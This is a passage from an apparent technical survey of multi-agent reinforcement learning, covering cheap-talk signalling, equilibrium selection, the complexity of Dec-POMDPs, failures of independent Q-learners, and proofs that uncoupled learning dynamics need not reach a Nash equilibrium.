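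The sender can do better if it can commit to a signalling rule before it sees the state. In the example with b = 2, committing to honesty would earn agent 1 a reward of 1.6. It would earn 1.9 by always sending 1 in state 1 and also sending 1 in state 0 with probability 3/7. After a signal of 1, both states are equally likely, so agent 2 is just willing to guess 1. Agent 2 earns 0.7, no more than it would without any signal. Garrido-Merchán presents the same calculation as a story about a prosecutor, taken from work by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, but by committing to an investigation that also implicates some innocent defendants, the prosecutor persuades a rational judge to convict 60%.

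Repetition can also make signals credible. Suppose the agents play the b = 2 game every round with a new state, and agent 2 learns afterwards whether its guess was right. Agent 2 believes the signals until it catches a lie, and ignores them from then on. By lying, agent 1 gains one point immediately but loses 0.9 points in every later round, so honesty is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least about 0.53.

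The threat of punishment in this arrangement is less convincing because, after a lie, both agents would rather forgive and start again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) excludes punishments that both sides would prefer to abandon. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, the receiver's best achievable payoff then falls as the sender's bias grows, but it stays above the babbling level for any size of bias.

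Learning agents may fail to communicate even when an informative equilibrium exists. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reviews experiments in which self-interested neural-network agents made little use of cheap talk. This result alone does not identify the cause. Agents that babble may have rewards that rule out honesty, as with b = 2, or they may have settled on the worse of two equilibria, as they could with a common reward. Some researchers gave agents an extra reward for influencing one another, which improved coordination. Garrido-Merchán points out that babbling is still an equilibrium with this bonus, since no message can influence a listener that ignores all messages.

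### When revealing information helps

When players share a reward, giving a teammate more information can never lower the best reward the team can achieve, because the teammate can ignore it. For the same reason, when rewards are opposed, more information can never hurt the opponent, so a player can never gain by revealing it.

With individual rewards, revealing the state can raise or lower agent 1's reward. If agent 1 could prove what the state was in the b = 2 game, always doing so would raise its reward from 0.7 to 1.6. But if the state were 1 with probability 0.6, then with no information, agent 2 would always guess 1, and agent 1 would earn 2.6. Always revealing the state would reduce that to 2.2.

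### What counts as a solution

A Dec-POMDP is an optimization problem whose solution is a joint policy with the highest possible reward. Every such policy is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that could gain by deviating would raise the common reward above its maximum. But not every Nash equilibrium is optimal, as babbling shows, and Garrido-Merchán notes that an equilibrium's reward can be arbitrarily far below the maximum. Suppose two agents each get 0 if both choose A, K if both choose B, and −1 if their choices differ. Both choosing A is an equilibrium however large K is.

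The solution to a two-agent zero-sum game with a finite horizon is the game's value and a policy for each agent that guarantees that value. Delage and colleagues note that all Nash equilibria have this value even when the state is hidden, so equilibrium policies are interchangeable, as in Shapley's games.

With individual rewards, a solution usually means some kind of equilibrium, and choosing among the possible equilibria is called equilibrium selection. Hansen and colleagues observe that this is more straightforward in cooperative games, where the agents can look for the highest common reward.

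Even then there may be ties. In the signalling game with a common reward, the agents also earn 1 each if agent 1 always sends the opposite of the state and agent 2 reverses it. An honest sender paired with a guesser that reverses signals earns 0, which is worse than babbling. Two training runs could therefore each reach a perfect score and still produce incompatible agents. Garrido-Merchán recommends testing for this with cross-play, pairing agents from different runs.

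One way to select an equilibrium is to choose the payoff-dominant one, which is better for everyone than the alternatives. This criterion favours honest signalling when b = 0.5. It cannot decide between the equilibria of the two caregivers from the previous section, because each caregiver prefers the one in which the other does the feeding.

The equilibrium with the highest payoffs for every agent may also be riskier to aim for. Suppose two agents get 10 each if both choose A and 7 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both choosing A is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but an agent should choose A only if it thinks the other will do so with probability at least 7/9. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called equilibria like the one where both choose B risk-dominant, because B is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other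 is equally likely to choose A or B.

### Measuring progress

When agents share a reward, the team's average reward is a good measure of progress, provided that the agents that trained together will also act together.

With opposed rewards, an agent's average reward depends heavily on its opponent's mistakes. In the zero-sum signalling game, if agent 2 believes every signal, it earns 1 against an honest opponent and 0 against a liar. A better measure of a policy is its exploitability, which is the value of the game minus what the policy earns against the opponent's best reply. Believing every signal has an exploitability of 0.7, and always guessing 0 has an exploitability of 0. Littman's soccer experiment used challengers to test policies in this way.

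One can bound exploitability without knowing the value of the game. Suppose agent 1 tells the truth 80% of the time in each state. Agent 2's best reply is to believe it, which earns 0.8, so the value is at most 0.8. Agent 2 can secure 0.7 by always guessing 0, so the value is at least 0.7. Neither policy can therefore be more than 0.1 from optimal. Delage and colleagues describe a method that searches for both agents' policies in parallel and measures its error by the gap between the two bounds.

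With individual rewards, researchers often use NashConv, the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to its best reply. It is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium, but it cannot rank equilibria. With b = 0.5, it is zero for both honest signalling and babbling. With b = 2, moving from honest signalling to babbling lowers NashConv from 0.7 to 0 but makes both agents worse off. The agents' total reward is higher under honest signalling in that game, but it does not show that agent 1 would gain by lying.

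### Training the agents together

A designer who trains all the agents can give them information during training that they will not have later. The designer can also choose a signalling code and install it in both members of a team, so that they don't have to agree on one themselves. The code stops working if one of them is later paired with an agent trained elsewhere. In a two-agent zero-sum game, the agents have nothing to agree on.

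With individual rewards, a designer can train any joint policy, but the policy will last only if it is an equilibrium or the agents stop learning. With b = 2, the designer could train honest signalling and raise the agents' total from 1.4 to 2.6. But if agent 1 then continued to learn from its own reward, it could raise that reward from 1.6 to 2.3 by always sending 1. Agent 2 would then be right only 30% of the time until it adapted.

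### The complexity of teamwork

Agreeing on a goal does not make the team's problem easy to solve. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is much harder than solving a POMDP. They studied the yes-or-no question of whether some joint policy earns an expected total of at least K, under these conditions:

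- There are at least two agents.
- The horizon is finite and smaller than the number of states.
- There is no discounting.
- Each agent's policy may use its whole history of observations.

The problem is then NEXP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The corresponding problem is P-complete for an MDP, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, so a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory.

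Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs exists. If EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, also differs from NEXP, as most researchers believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

The problem belongs to NEXP. A joint policy lists an action for every history, so it is exponentially long, but one can write it down and calculate its expected reward in exponential time.

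Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any in NEXP by turning a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can cover an n by n grid so that all neighbours match. Writing down n takes few digits even when the grid is enormous, so the puzzle's description can be short. In the game, each agent learns one randomly chosen position, bit by bit, and then names a tile for it. The agents receive a penalty if their positions are the same and their tiles differ, or if their positions are adjacent and their tiles don't match.

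A single agent that knew both positions could name two tiles that fit. The two agents don't know each other's positions, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both have memorized the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Much of the proof deals with keeping the game small. Storing both positions would take exponentially many states, so the game's state stores only one randomly chosen bit of each. The agents must later repeat their positions without knowing which bits will be checked.

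The result also holds for Dec-MDPs, in which the agents' observations together determine the state, so the problem is hard even when no information is hidden from the team as a whole. If a fixed number of teammates could share every observation without penalty, they could act as one POMDP agent, and the complexity would fall to PSPACE. Unlike teammates, agents with individual rewards may have a reason to lie, so giving them a communication channel does not have the same effect.

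The problem is also easier if the agents affect each other less. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that if each agent's transitions and observations are independent of the other agents, a Dec-MDP is only NP-complete. The agents then interact only through the common reward.

### Competing teams

In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) asked whether the first of two teams, each with k agents, has policies that give every member a positive expected reward whatever policies the second team uses. The horizon equals the number of bits in the game's description, and each policy is a deterministic function of the agent's observation history.

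For teams of at least two, the problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, the class of problems that a NEXP computation can solve if it can also get immediate answers to NP problems. An algorithm can guess the first team's policies, as in a Dec-POMDP, and then use the oracle to check whether the second team has a reply that defeats them. The hardness proof extends the tiling puzzle so that the first team must tile a grid in a way that prevents the second team from continuing the tiling from its last row.

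Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open the cases of one agent against another and one agent against many. In *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Allen obtains the same complexity for teams of any size under a particular definition of rational competition.

Memory accounts for much of the difficulty. Goldsmith and Mundhenk also show that the cooperative problem is only NP-complete if every agent must use a memoryless policy, the same complexity as for a single POMDP agent under that restriction. A memoryless policy is short enough to write down and evaluate in polynomial time.

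### Why two opponents can be easier than two teammates

Optimal policies are easier to compute for two individual opponents who may randomize. If the horizon is finite and both players have perfect recall, linear programming can find these policies in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

The obvious linear program has a variable for every complete plan, which soon becomes far too many. The sequence form avoids this. Romanovskii published the central idea in 1962, and Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed it into practical algorithms in the 1990s. It replaces the probabilities of plans with a weight x(h, a) for each of a player's histories h and actions a. The weight is the product of the player's own action probabilities along h, multiplied by the probability of then choosing a. The weights must satisfy

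Σₐ x(h, a) = x(h′, a′),

where h′ is the player's history one round before h, and a′ is the action it took then. At the first decision the weights add up to 1. To recover the policy, one divides x(h, a) by the sum of the weights at h.

The probability of any complete course of play is the product of one weight from each player and the probability of the chance events. If one player's weights are fixed, the expected reward is linear in the other's, so a linear program can find the minimax solution. With two actions and two observations per player, each player has 170 weights instead of 32,768 plans in a four-round game, and 682 weights instead of more than two billion plans in a five-round game.

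In the zero-sum signalling game, agent 1's history is the state s and its action is the signal m. After signal m, agent 2 makes whichever guess is more likely to be right, so its best reply earns

Σₘ max{0.3 x(1, m), 0.7 x(0, m)}.

The weights x(0, m) add up to 1, so this total is at least 0.7. Babbling makes it exactly 0.7.

The method requires perfect recall because each history must determine the player's own earlier actions. A team acting as a single player lacks perfect recall, since one member acts without knowing what the other has seen. The probability of the team's actions is then a product of its members' weights, so the expected reward is no longer linear in those weights. Garrido-Merchán cites a proof by Koller and Megiddo that computing what a player can guarantee itself is NP-hard without perfect recall, even when running time is measured against the size of the tree.

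The game tree grows exponentially with the horizon, so linear programming takes time exponential in the length of the game's description, assuming the horizon is no larger than the number of states. If EXP and NEXP differ, this is still better than the worst case for a Dec-POMDP, so a game between two opponents with perfect recall can be easier to solve than a problem with two teammates.

Some methods for zero-sum games lack such a guarantee. The double oracle algorithm starts with a few policies for each player, solves the game restricted to those policies, adds each player's best reply to the solution, and repeats. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, construct partially observable games in which the algorithm needs exponentially many rounds.

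The sequence form also describes two-player games with individual rewards compactly, but a linear program can no longer solve them. Each player's policy must be a best reply under its own reward function, which leads to a linear complementarity problem. Garrido-Merchán notes that Lemke's algorithm, the standard method for such problems, can solve it but does not run in polynomial time.

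## How independent learners fail, from the experiments of 1993 to policy gradients

An independent learner updates its policy using only its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This is the simplest way to apply reinforcement learning to a POMG, because any single-agent algorithm can be used. It also saves memory. For seven agents with six actions each, independent Q-learners store 42 values per state in total, while a single table over joint actions stores 279,936 (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*).

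### Tan's hunters

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (Tan, 1993) reports an early test of independent learning. Hunters chase randomly moving prey on a grid, and each hunter moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. A hunter sees only nearby squares, and its observation is the relative position of the closest prey in view. It receives a reward for a capture and a penalty for every other move. Each hunter runs Q-learning with its observation in place of the state.

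When one hunter could capture a prey alone, two hunters learned faster if they shared a Q-table, occasionally averaged their tables, or sent each other complete records of successful hunts, but independent hunters eventually did just as well. Hunters that told each other what they saw needed fewer steps per capture even after they had finished learning, provided that they could see far enough. With the shortest range of vision, sharing what they saw made them slower during training and no better afterwards.

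In a harder version, a capture required two hunters on or next to the same prey. With two hunters and two prey, each independent hunter tended to go straight for the prey it saw, and the hunters succeeded if they happened to choose the same one. Their performance stopped improving and fluctuated around a level above 100 steps per capture. Hunters that could also see their partner's relative position needed fewer than 100, and hunters that told each other what they saw did better still.

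Both cooperative types learned more slowly at first because their tables were larger. A hunter that sees two squares in each direction has 26 possible observations of the prey, counting "none in view". If it also observes its partner in the same way, it has 676 possible combined observations.

All these hunters learned at the same time, including the ones that could see each other. Tan's comparison therefore measures how much performance the hunters lose when they cannot see a partner, and provides little evidence about how much they lose by learning simultaneously. The loss from not seeing a partner probably varies with the task. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) notes that surveys still do not settle how independent and centralized Q-learning compare in predator–prey games with limits on speed and stamina.

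### The condition that fails

Suppose for now that every agent sees the state. The rewards and transition probabilities one agent experiences are averages over the others' actions, so they change when the others change their policies, even though the rules of the game stay fixed. This violates the first condition in Watkins and Dayan's proof, that the environment is stationary.

Shoham and colleagues object that a Q-learning table entry Q(s, aᵢ) has no single correct value in this setting, since the value depends on the other agents' actions. They also argue that updating the table with the largest Q-value in the next state no longer makes sense.

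The proof's conditions on step size can make matters worse. In the game where two agents get 10 each if their choices match, suppose one agent always chooses A, while its partner chooses A for 100 rounds and B from then on. If the first agent uses step size 1/k on the k-th try, it needs 100 failures before its value for A falls from 10 to 5. With a constant step size of 0.1, it needs only seven. But a constant step size violates the convergence conditions and makes the agent react to accidents, so a single exploratory B from a reliable partner lowers the value from 10 to 9.

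Such accidents become common in large groups. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one of them explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ten agents that each explore 10% of the time, this is 65%.

### Cycling

In matching pennies, the earlier game with the hidden penny, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if they choose the same side and loses 1 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

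Let α and β be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose heads. Player 1's expected reward is (2α − 1)(2β − 1), which changes at the rate 4β − 2 as α increases. Player 2's reward changes at the rate 2 − 4α as β increases. Suppose each player repeatedly adds 0.05 times its own rate to its own probability, and both do so simultaneously. Writing x = α − 1/2 and y = β − 1/2, one step gives

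x ← x + 0.2y and y ← y − 0.2x.

The new squared distance from equilibrium is (x + 0.2y)² + (y − 0.2x)² = 1.04(x² + y²). The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.04, or about 2%, at every step:

| Step | Player 1's probability of heads | Player 2's probability of heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.499 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
| 16 | 0.363 | 0.502 | 0.137 |
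| 24 | 0.504 | 0.660 | 0.160 |
| 32 | 0.687 | 0.494 | 0.187 |

Player 1 starts with too many heads, so player 2 moves towards tails. Player 1 follows, player 2 moves back towards heads, and after about 32 steps they have come full circle, further out than before. The distance reaches 0.5 after about 82 steps, when the probabilities can run into the limits of 0 and 1. A step size of 0.005 slows this down to about 8,000 steps but does not prevent it. (Littman's Q-learning soccer players had a more basic problem, since their deterministic policies could not randomize at all.)

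Average rewards can converge even when the strategies don't. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) proves that when both players take gradient steps in any two-player game with two actions each, either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or each player's average reward converges to its reward at a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with infinitely small steps, the strategies move in a circle around the equilibrium. Player 1's reward is 4xy, which averages to zero over a full circle, equal to its reward at the equilibrium. If both players want to match, the same kind of calculation shows that they normally end up choosing the same side every time.

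The theorem also holds for step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/k^(2/3), but it does not cover a constant step size like 0.05. It assumes that each player sees the other's current probabilities. A player's current strategy can also be unsafe even when the average is good. At step 32 in the table, an opponent that always chose tails would win 0.37 per round from player 1.

### Settling for a poor equilibrium

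Conflict is not necessary for failure. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced the climbing game in 1998, in which both agents receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to choose a. But learners start by exploring, and against a partner that picks each action with probability 1/3, the average rewards are:

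| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| **Agent 2** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents learn to prefer c. As they explore less, they can move to a better outcome, though not the best one. Once agent 2 picks a random action less than 12% of the time and otherwise chooses c, agent 1 does better with b. Once agent 1 explores less than about 8% of the time, agent 2 does better with b too, and both get 7. They then stay at b, because an agent that tries a alone gets −30. Had they started at a, they would have stayed there, since a is the best reply to a partner that chooses a when not exploring, unless that partner explores more than half the time.

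Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning on this game 500 times, using the best exploration schedule they could find. The agents reached the optimum in 16% of runs.

Results can depend heavily on that schedule. In the related penalty game, two agents get 10 if both choose a or both choose c, −100 if one chooses a and the other c, 2 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. The agents chose actions at random, favouring those with higher Q-values, and a "temperature" controlled how strongly. The temperature started at 5,000 and was multiplied by a constant factor each round. The agents reached the optimum in 96.6% of runs with a factor of 0.997, in about 73% with 0.998, and in none with 0.9.

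Claus and Boutilier conjectured that independent Q-learners with decreasing exploration converge to an equilibrium in common-reward games, but Shoham and colleagues note that the conjecture came without a formal proof. Even if it is true, the learners could converge to a suboptimal equilibrium, such as both choosing b in the climbing game. The same problem arises when agents have individual rewards. In the previous section's game with a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant equilibrium, A is worth 5 and B is worth 7.5 against a partner who explores at random, so learners tend towards B although both would be better off if they both chose A.

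### Hidden states and missing memory

Hidden state can make a learner fail even without other agents. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while B gives −R and leaves it where it is. In the second state, the effects of A and B are swapped.

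An agent that remembers its last action can alternate. It receives −R once if it starts with the wrong action, and then earns R at every step. A deterministic memoryless policy always chooses the same action, so after at most one success it gets −R forever.

Choosing at random helps. If a memoryless agent chooses A with probability p, it spends a fraction 1 − p of its time in the state where A is correct and a fraction p in the other. Its long-run average reward is

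R[(1 − p)(2p − 1) + p(1 − 2p)] = −R(2p − 1)²,

which is at most 0, at p = 1/2. The gap between the policy with memory and the best memoryless one is therefore R per step, and R can be arbitrarily large.

Q-learning does not even find the random policy. Singh and colleagues prove that if the agent follows a fixed exploratory policy, Q-learning on observations still converges, but the values depend on that policy. In an MDP, the final Q-values don't depend on the exploratory policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In the example above, an agent that explores with equal probabilities is in each state equally often, so A and B each give an average reward of 0 and both Q-values converge to 0. The agent then has no reason to prefer either action, and a greedy choice between them leads to −R per step.

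Finding the best memoryless policy directly is NP-hard, although *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that some learning algorithms often do well in practice. Williams and Singh (1998) searched for stochastic memoryless policies in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* because methods that estimate the hidden state require so much computation.

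### Equilibria that gradient steps avoid

Policy-gradient methods, which suit large problems, adjust a policy's parameters directly in the direction that increases the agent's expected return fastest. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, found games in which no step size is small enough to guarantee convergence, although matching pennies might suggest that these methods need only smaller steps.

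In a linear-quadratic game, the state is a vector z, which might hold a vehicle's position and speed. Every agent i observes z and applies a control uᵢ = −Kᵢz. The next state is Az + ΣBᵢuᵢ, and agent i's loss at each step is zᵀQᵢz + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ. The agent learns the matrix Kᵢ, while the game fixes A, Bᵢ, Qᵢ and Rᵢ.

Policy gradient finds the optimum when there is only one agent. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that with several agents, every point where all their gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium, so the agents can converge only to an equilibrium, though they may never converge at all.

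A simpler game shows how this can happen. Player 1 picks a number x to minimize x²/2 + 2xy, and player 2 picks y to minimize y²/2 + 2xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can lower its loss by moving alone. If they start at x = 0.1 and y = −0.1, player 1's gradient is x + 2y = −0.1, so a gradient descent step with step size 0.05 raises x to 0.105. Player 2's step lowers y to −0.105. Each player's move steepens the other's gradient, and the displacement from equilibrium grows by 5% per step. If both start at 0.1 instead, the displacement shrinks by 15% per step. Almost every starting point has some displacement in the direction that grows, where x and y have opposite signs, and this part eventually dominates.

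An equilibrium of this type is a saddle point of the learning process. In one of Mazumdar and colleagues' games, the agents have four parameters in total. Near the equilibrium, a step of size 0.05 shrinks displacements in two directions and enlarges them in the other two, by about 1% and 0.3%. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't reverse it. The set of nearby starting points that lead to such an equilibrium has probability zero, so agents with random initial policies almost surely miss it.

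To see how common saddle points are, the researchers sampled 1,000 two-player games with random matrices A for each choice of the other settings. Depending on those settings, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient avoids. The games all came from one small family, but the results show that the problem can arise without an elaborate construction.

In two of the games, Mazumdar and colleagues started the agents within 0.25 of the equilibrium, and the agents moved away and settled into a cycle. The average policy over the cycle was not the equilibrium policy, and the average payoffs did not necessarily match the equilibrium payoffs, so Singh, Kearns and Mansour's result does not extend to these games. Mazumdar and colleagues add that agents that estimate their gradients from samples face the same difficulty, because on average they follow the same path.

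### A changed partner or a changed state

In a POMG, an agent has to deal with hidden states and changing partners at once, and its rewards may not reveal which of them caused a bad result. Consider the two caregivers again, and suppose they play many separate rounds. One of them has learned to ignore the baby because its partner feeds it whenever the partner hears crying. It hears crying, ignores it, and loses 10. There are several possible explanations:

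- The partner's policy is the same, but this time it did not hear the crying.
- The partner heard the crying and tried ignoring it once, to explore.
- The partner has stopped feeding the baby.

The first caregiver should change its policy only in the third case. Leaving exploration aside, a loss of 10 has probability 0.16 if the partner still responds to crying and 0.8 if it has stopped. A caregiver that initially thought there was a 10% chance that its partner had stopped should raise that to 36% after one such loss and 74% after two in a row. An independent Q-learner instead averages all the losses into one number, whatever caused them.

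Memory could help an agent tell these cases apart, but it also gives the agent more to learn. With two actions and two observations, there are 1,024 possible sequences of the last five action–observation pairs. Each table entry receives fewer updates, and the partner's policy may change considerably between them. If the partner also uses memory, its behaviour depends on a history that the agent cannot see.

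Matignon and colleagues tested agents with coarse observations in a game where four predators must surround one prey. Each predator sees only the rough direction and distance of each teammate and the prey, so it has 65,536 possible observations. Independent Q-learners took more than 5,000 trials of 1,000 steps each to make their first captures. They improved quickly after that, but their policies remained unstable.

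### Optimism, leniency and learning fast when losing

Several remedies for poor equilibria make agents discount bad results, on the theory that a partner's exploration probably caused them. The extreme version is distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller published in 2000. An agent raises a Q-value when a result is better than expected and never lowers it. Together with a rule for choosing among equally good actions, this provably finds an optimal joint policy in deterministic common-reward Markov games. When rewards are random, the agent overestimates an action after a lucky result. If the reward when both agents choose b in the climbing game is 14 or 0 with equal probability, the Q-value for b rises to 14 and stays there, so the agent prefers b to a certain 11, even though the average reward is only 7.

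Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is less extreme. An agent uses a step size α when a result is better than its current estimate and a smaller step size β when it is worse. Suppose β is a tenth of α, and agent 1 in the climbing game faces a partner that chooses at random. Its value for a settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

10(11 − Q) = (Q + 30) + (Q − 0), so Q ≈ 6.7.

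The corresponding values for b and c are about 4.8 and 4.2. The best action now looks best to both agents. But the bias remains after exploration ends. If the reward when both agents choose b is either 14 or 0, an agent whose partner always chooses b estimates the value of b at about 12.7, again more than 11, when it is actually 7.

Lenient learning, introduced by Liviu Panait, Keith Sullivan and Sean Luke in 2006, reduces the optimism over time. Each action has its own temperature, which falls whenever the agent chooses that action. The agent ignores many poor results while the temperature is high and counts more of them as it falls. Leniency is most useful early, when partners explore most. However, the designer has to tune separate schedules for leniency and exploration, which interact, and the original method applied only to matrix games.

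In 2002, Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso addressed cycling with the win-or-learn-fast (WoLF) principle. An agent changes its policy slowly when it is winning and quickly when it is losing. It counts as winning if its current policy has a higher expected value than the average of its past policies.

In matching pennies, where the average policy is close to the equilibrium, this turns the circle into an inward spiral. During each quarter turn, one player is winning and the other is losing. If the losing step size is twice the winning one and both are very small, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of √2 per quarter turn, or a factor of 4 per full turn.

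Matignon and colleagues compared these methods, except lenient learning, on common-reward matrix games. They also tested recursive FMQ, their own method for matrix games, which becomes more optimistic about an action the more often that action earns its highest reward. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at the optimum. Dashes mark combinations they did not test.

| | Penalty game | Climbing game | Climbing game, one random reward | Climbing game, all rewards random |
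|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning** | 97 | 16 | – | – |
| **Distributed Q-learning** | 100 | 100 | 7 | – |
| **Hysteretic Q-learning** | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| **Recursive FMQ** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| **WoLF** | 0 | 0 | – | – |

WoLF fails here because learning more slowly when winning doesn't make the agents try a risky action together. In the four-predator game, it had the best average of the methods tested, but in two of its five runs the predators had made no captures after 10,000 trials. Distributed Q-learning never learned to coordinate in that game because the coarse observations made results look random.

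Optimism also depends on shared interests. In matching pennies, an optimistic agent would learn that heads and tails are both worth 1, because each has won at some point, and would have no reason to prefer either. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would value defection at 0, as Friend-Q does, and keep expecting its partner to cooperate. WoLF does not assume shared interests. Like the other rules here, its dynamics are uncoupled, meaning that an agent's updates do not depend on the other agents' reward functions. Bowling and Veloso's evidence that it converges in larger zero-sum and general-sum games is experimental.

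## Proofs that no general guarantee exists, 2003 to 2026

Each remedy in the previous section works in some games and fails in others. Since 2003, researchers have proved that every learning rule in several broad classes fails in at least one game.

Most of these proofs concern matrix games, or Markov games in which every agent sees the state. They also apply to POMGs, because a matrix game is a POMG with a single state, and a Markov game of this kind is a POMG in which each agent's observation is the state. A learning rule that worked in every POMG would have to work in these games too.

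People often merge four different claims about equilibria:

| Claim | What researchers know |
|---|---|
| Some games have no equilibrium | False for finite-horizon POMGs and for discounted Markov games |
| No algorithm computes an equilibrium quickly | Probably true for Nash equilibria, and for some kinds of CCE in Markov games |
| Learners never reach an equilibrium | True in some games, for certain kinds of learning rule |
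| Learners need a very long time | Proved for no-regret learners in Markov games with many agents |

Efficient learners cannot quickly reach an equilibrium that is hard to compute, because running them would be a fast way to compute it. But learners can also fail to reach an equilibrium that is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Uncoupled learners

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who continuously adjust their mixed strategies in a matrix game. Let x be the list of everyone's current strategies and uᵢ player i's payoff function. Under uncoupled dynamics, player i's strategy changes at the rate

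ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ).

Player i can react to everyone's strategies, x, but only to its own payoffs. If two games differ only in the other players' payoffs, player i therefore moves the same way in both whenever x is the same. Such players know more than an independent learner, which does not see the others' strategies and has to discover its own payoffs.

The theorem concerns families of games with exactly one Nash equilibrium each, so the players do not have to choose between several. It asks for dynamics with these properties:

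- The players reach the equilibrium from every starting point.
- The dynamics are deterministic, and the rates of change vary smoothly with x.
- The equilibrium is stable, so small displacements from it die out exponentially.

Hart and Mas-Colell construct a game and show that no uncoupled dynamics have all these properties in every game near it, however small the neighborhood. They do not assume the players try to increase their payoffs, so the theorem also covers rules that look irrational.

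Without the restriction to uncoupled dynamics, the problem would be easy, because the rule ẋ = x* − x takes the players straight to the equilibrium x*. The restriction excludes this rule because x* depends on everyone's payoffs, and a player's rule in uncoupled dynamics can't depend on the other players' payoffs.

### The mismatching game

One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i gets aᵢ for choosing heads when the next player chooses tails, 1 for choosing tails when the next player chooses heads, and 0 for a match. In 1993, James Jordan introduced the version in which every aᵢ equals 1.

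Let xᵢ be the probability that player i chooses heads. If any player chose a side with certainty, the player before it would choose the opposite side with certainty, and so on round the circle. Three players in a circle cannot all differ from their neighbours, so in equilibrium everyone randomizes. Player i is willing to randomize only if heads and tails earn the same:

aᵢ(1 − xᵢ₊₁) = xᵢ₊₁, so xᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ).

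Each player's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on the previous player's payoffs, not its own. In Jordan's version, every player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose some uncoupled dynamics had all the required properties. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Raise a₃ from 1 to 1.1 and leave the other payoffs alone. The equilibrium moves to x₁ = 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524, with x₂ and x₃ still at 0.5. Nobody moves at that point, because it is the equilibrium of the new game.
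2. Player 1 has the same payoffs in both games. In Jordan's game, then, player 1 does not move at (0.524, 0.5, 0.5) either.
3. Other values of a₃ give the same result for every x₁ near 0.5. A change in x₁ alone therefore has no effect on player 1's rate of change, so ∂F₁/∂x₁ = 0 at the equilibrium. The same argument works for the other two players.
4. The matrix of all the derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, called the Jacobian, describes the dynamics near the equilibrium. Its diagonal is zero, and the diagonal of a matrix adds up to the sum of its eigenvalues. Stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which would make the sum negative.

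Changing a₂ as well shows that player 1's movement near the equilibrium does not depend on x₃ either. The Jacobian therefore has at most three non-zero entries, one for each player's reaction to the next, and its eigenvalues are the cube roots of their product. Unless the product is zero, at least one root has a positive real part, so some displacements grow.

Under gradient ascent in Jordan's game, player i changes xᵢ at the rate 1 − 2xᵢ₊₁, which is the derivative of that player's expected reward with respect to xᵢ. The three nonzero entries of the Jacobian are therefore −2, and its eigenvalues are −2 and 1 ± i√3. A displacement from the equilibrium shrinks if all three players share it equally. Any other displacement contains a part that spirals outwards, growing about 38-fold per turn, until some probability reaches 0 or 1. In matching pennies, by contrast, players who take infinitely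 small steps stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium.

When x₂ is 1/2, player 1 is indifferent between all its strategies. It should play the one that makes player 3 indifferent, but the way it adjusts its strategy cannot depend on player 3's payoffs. Q-values failed for a similar reason in the keep-or-send game.

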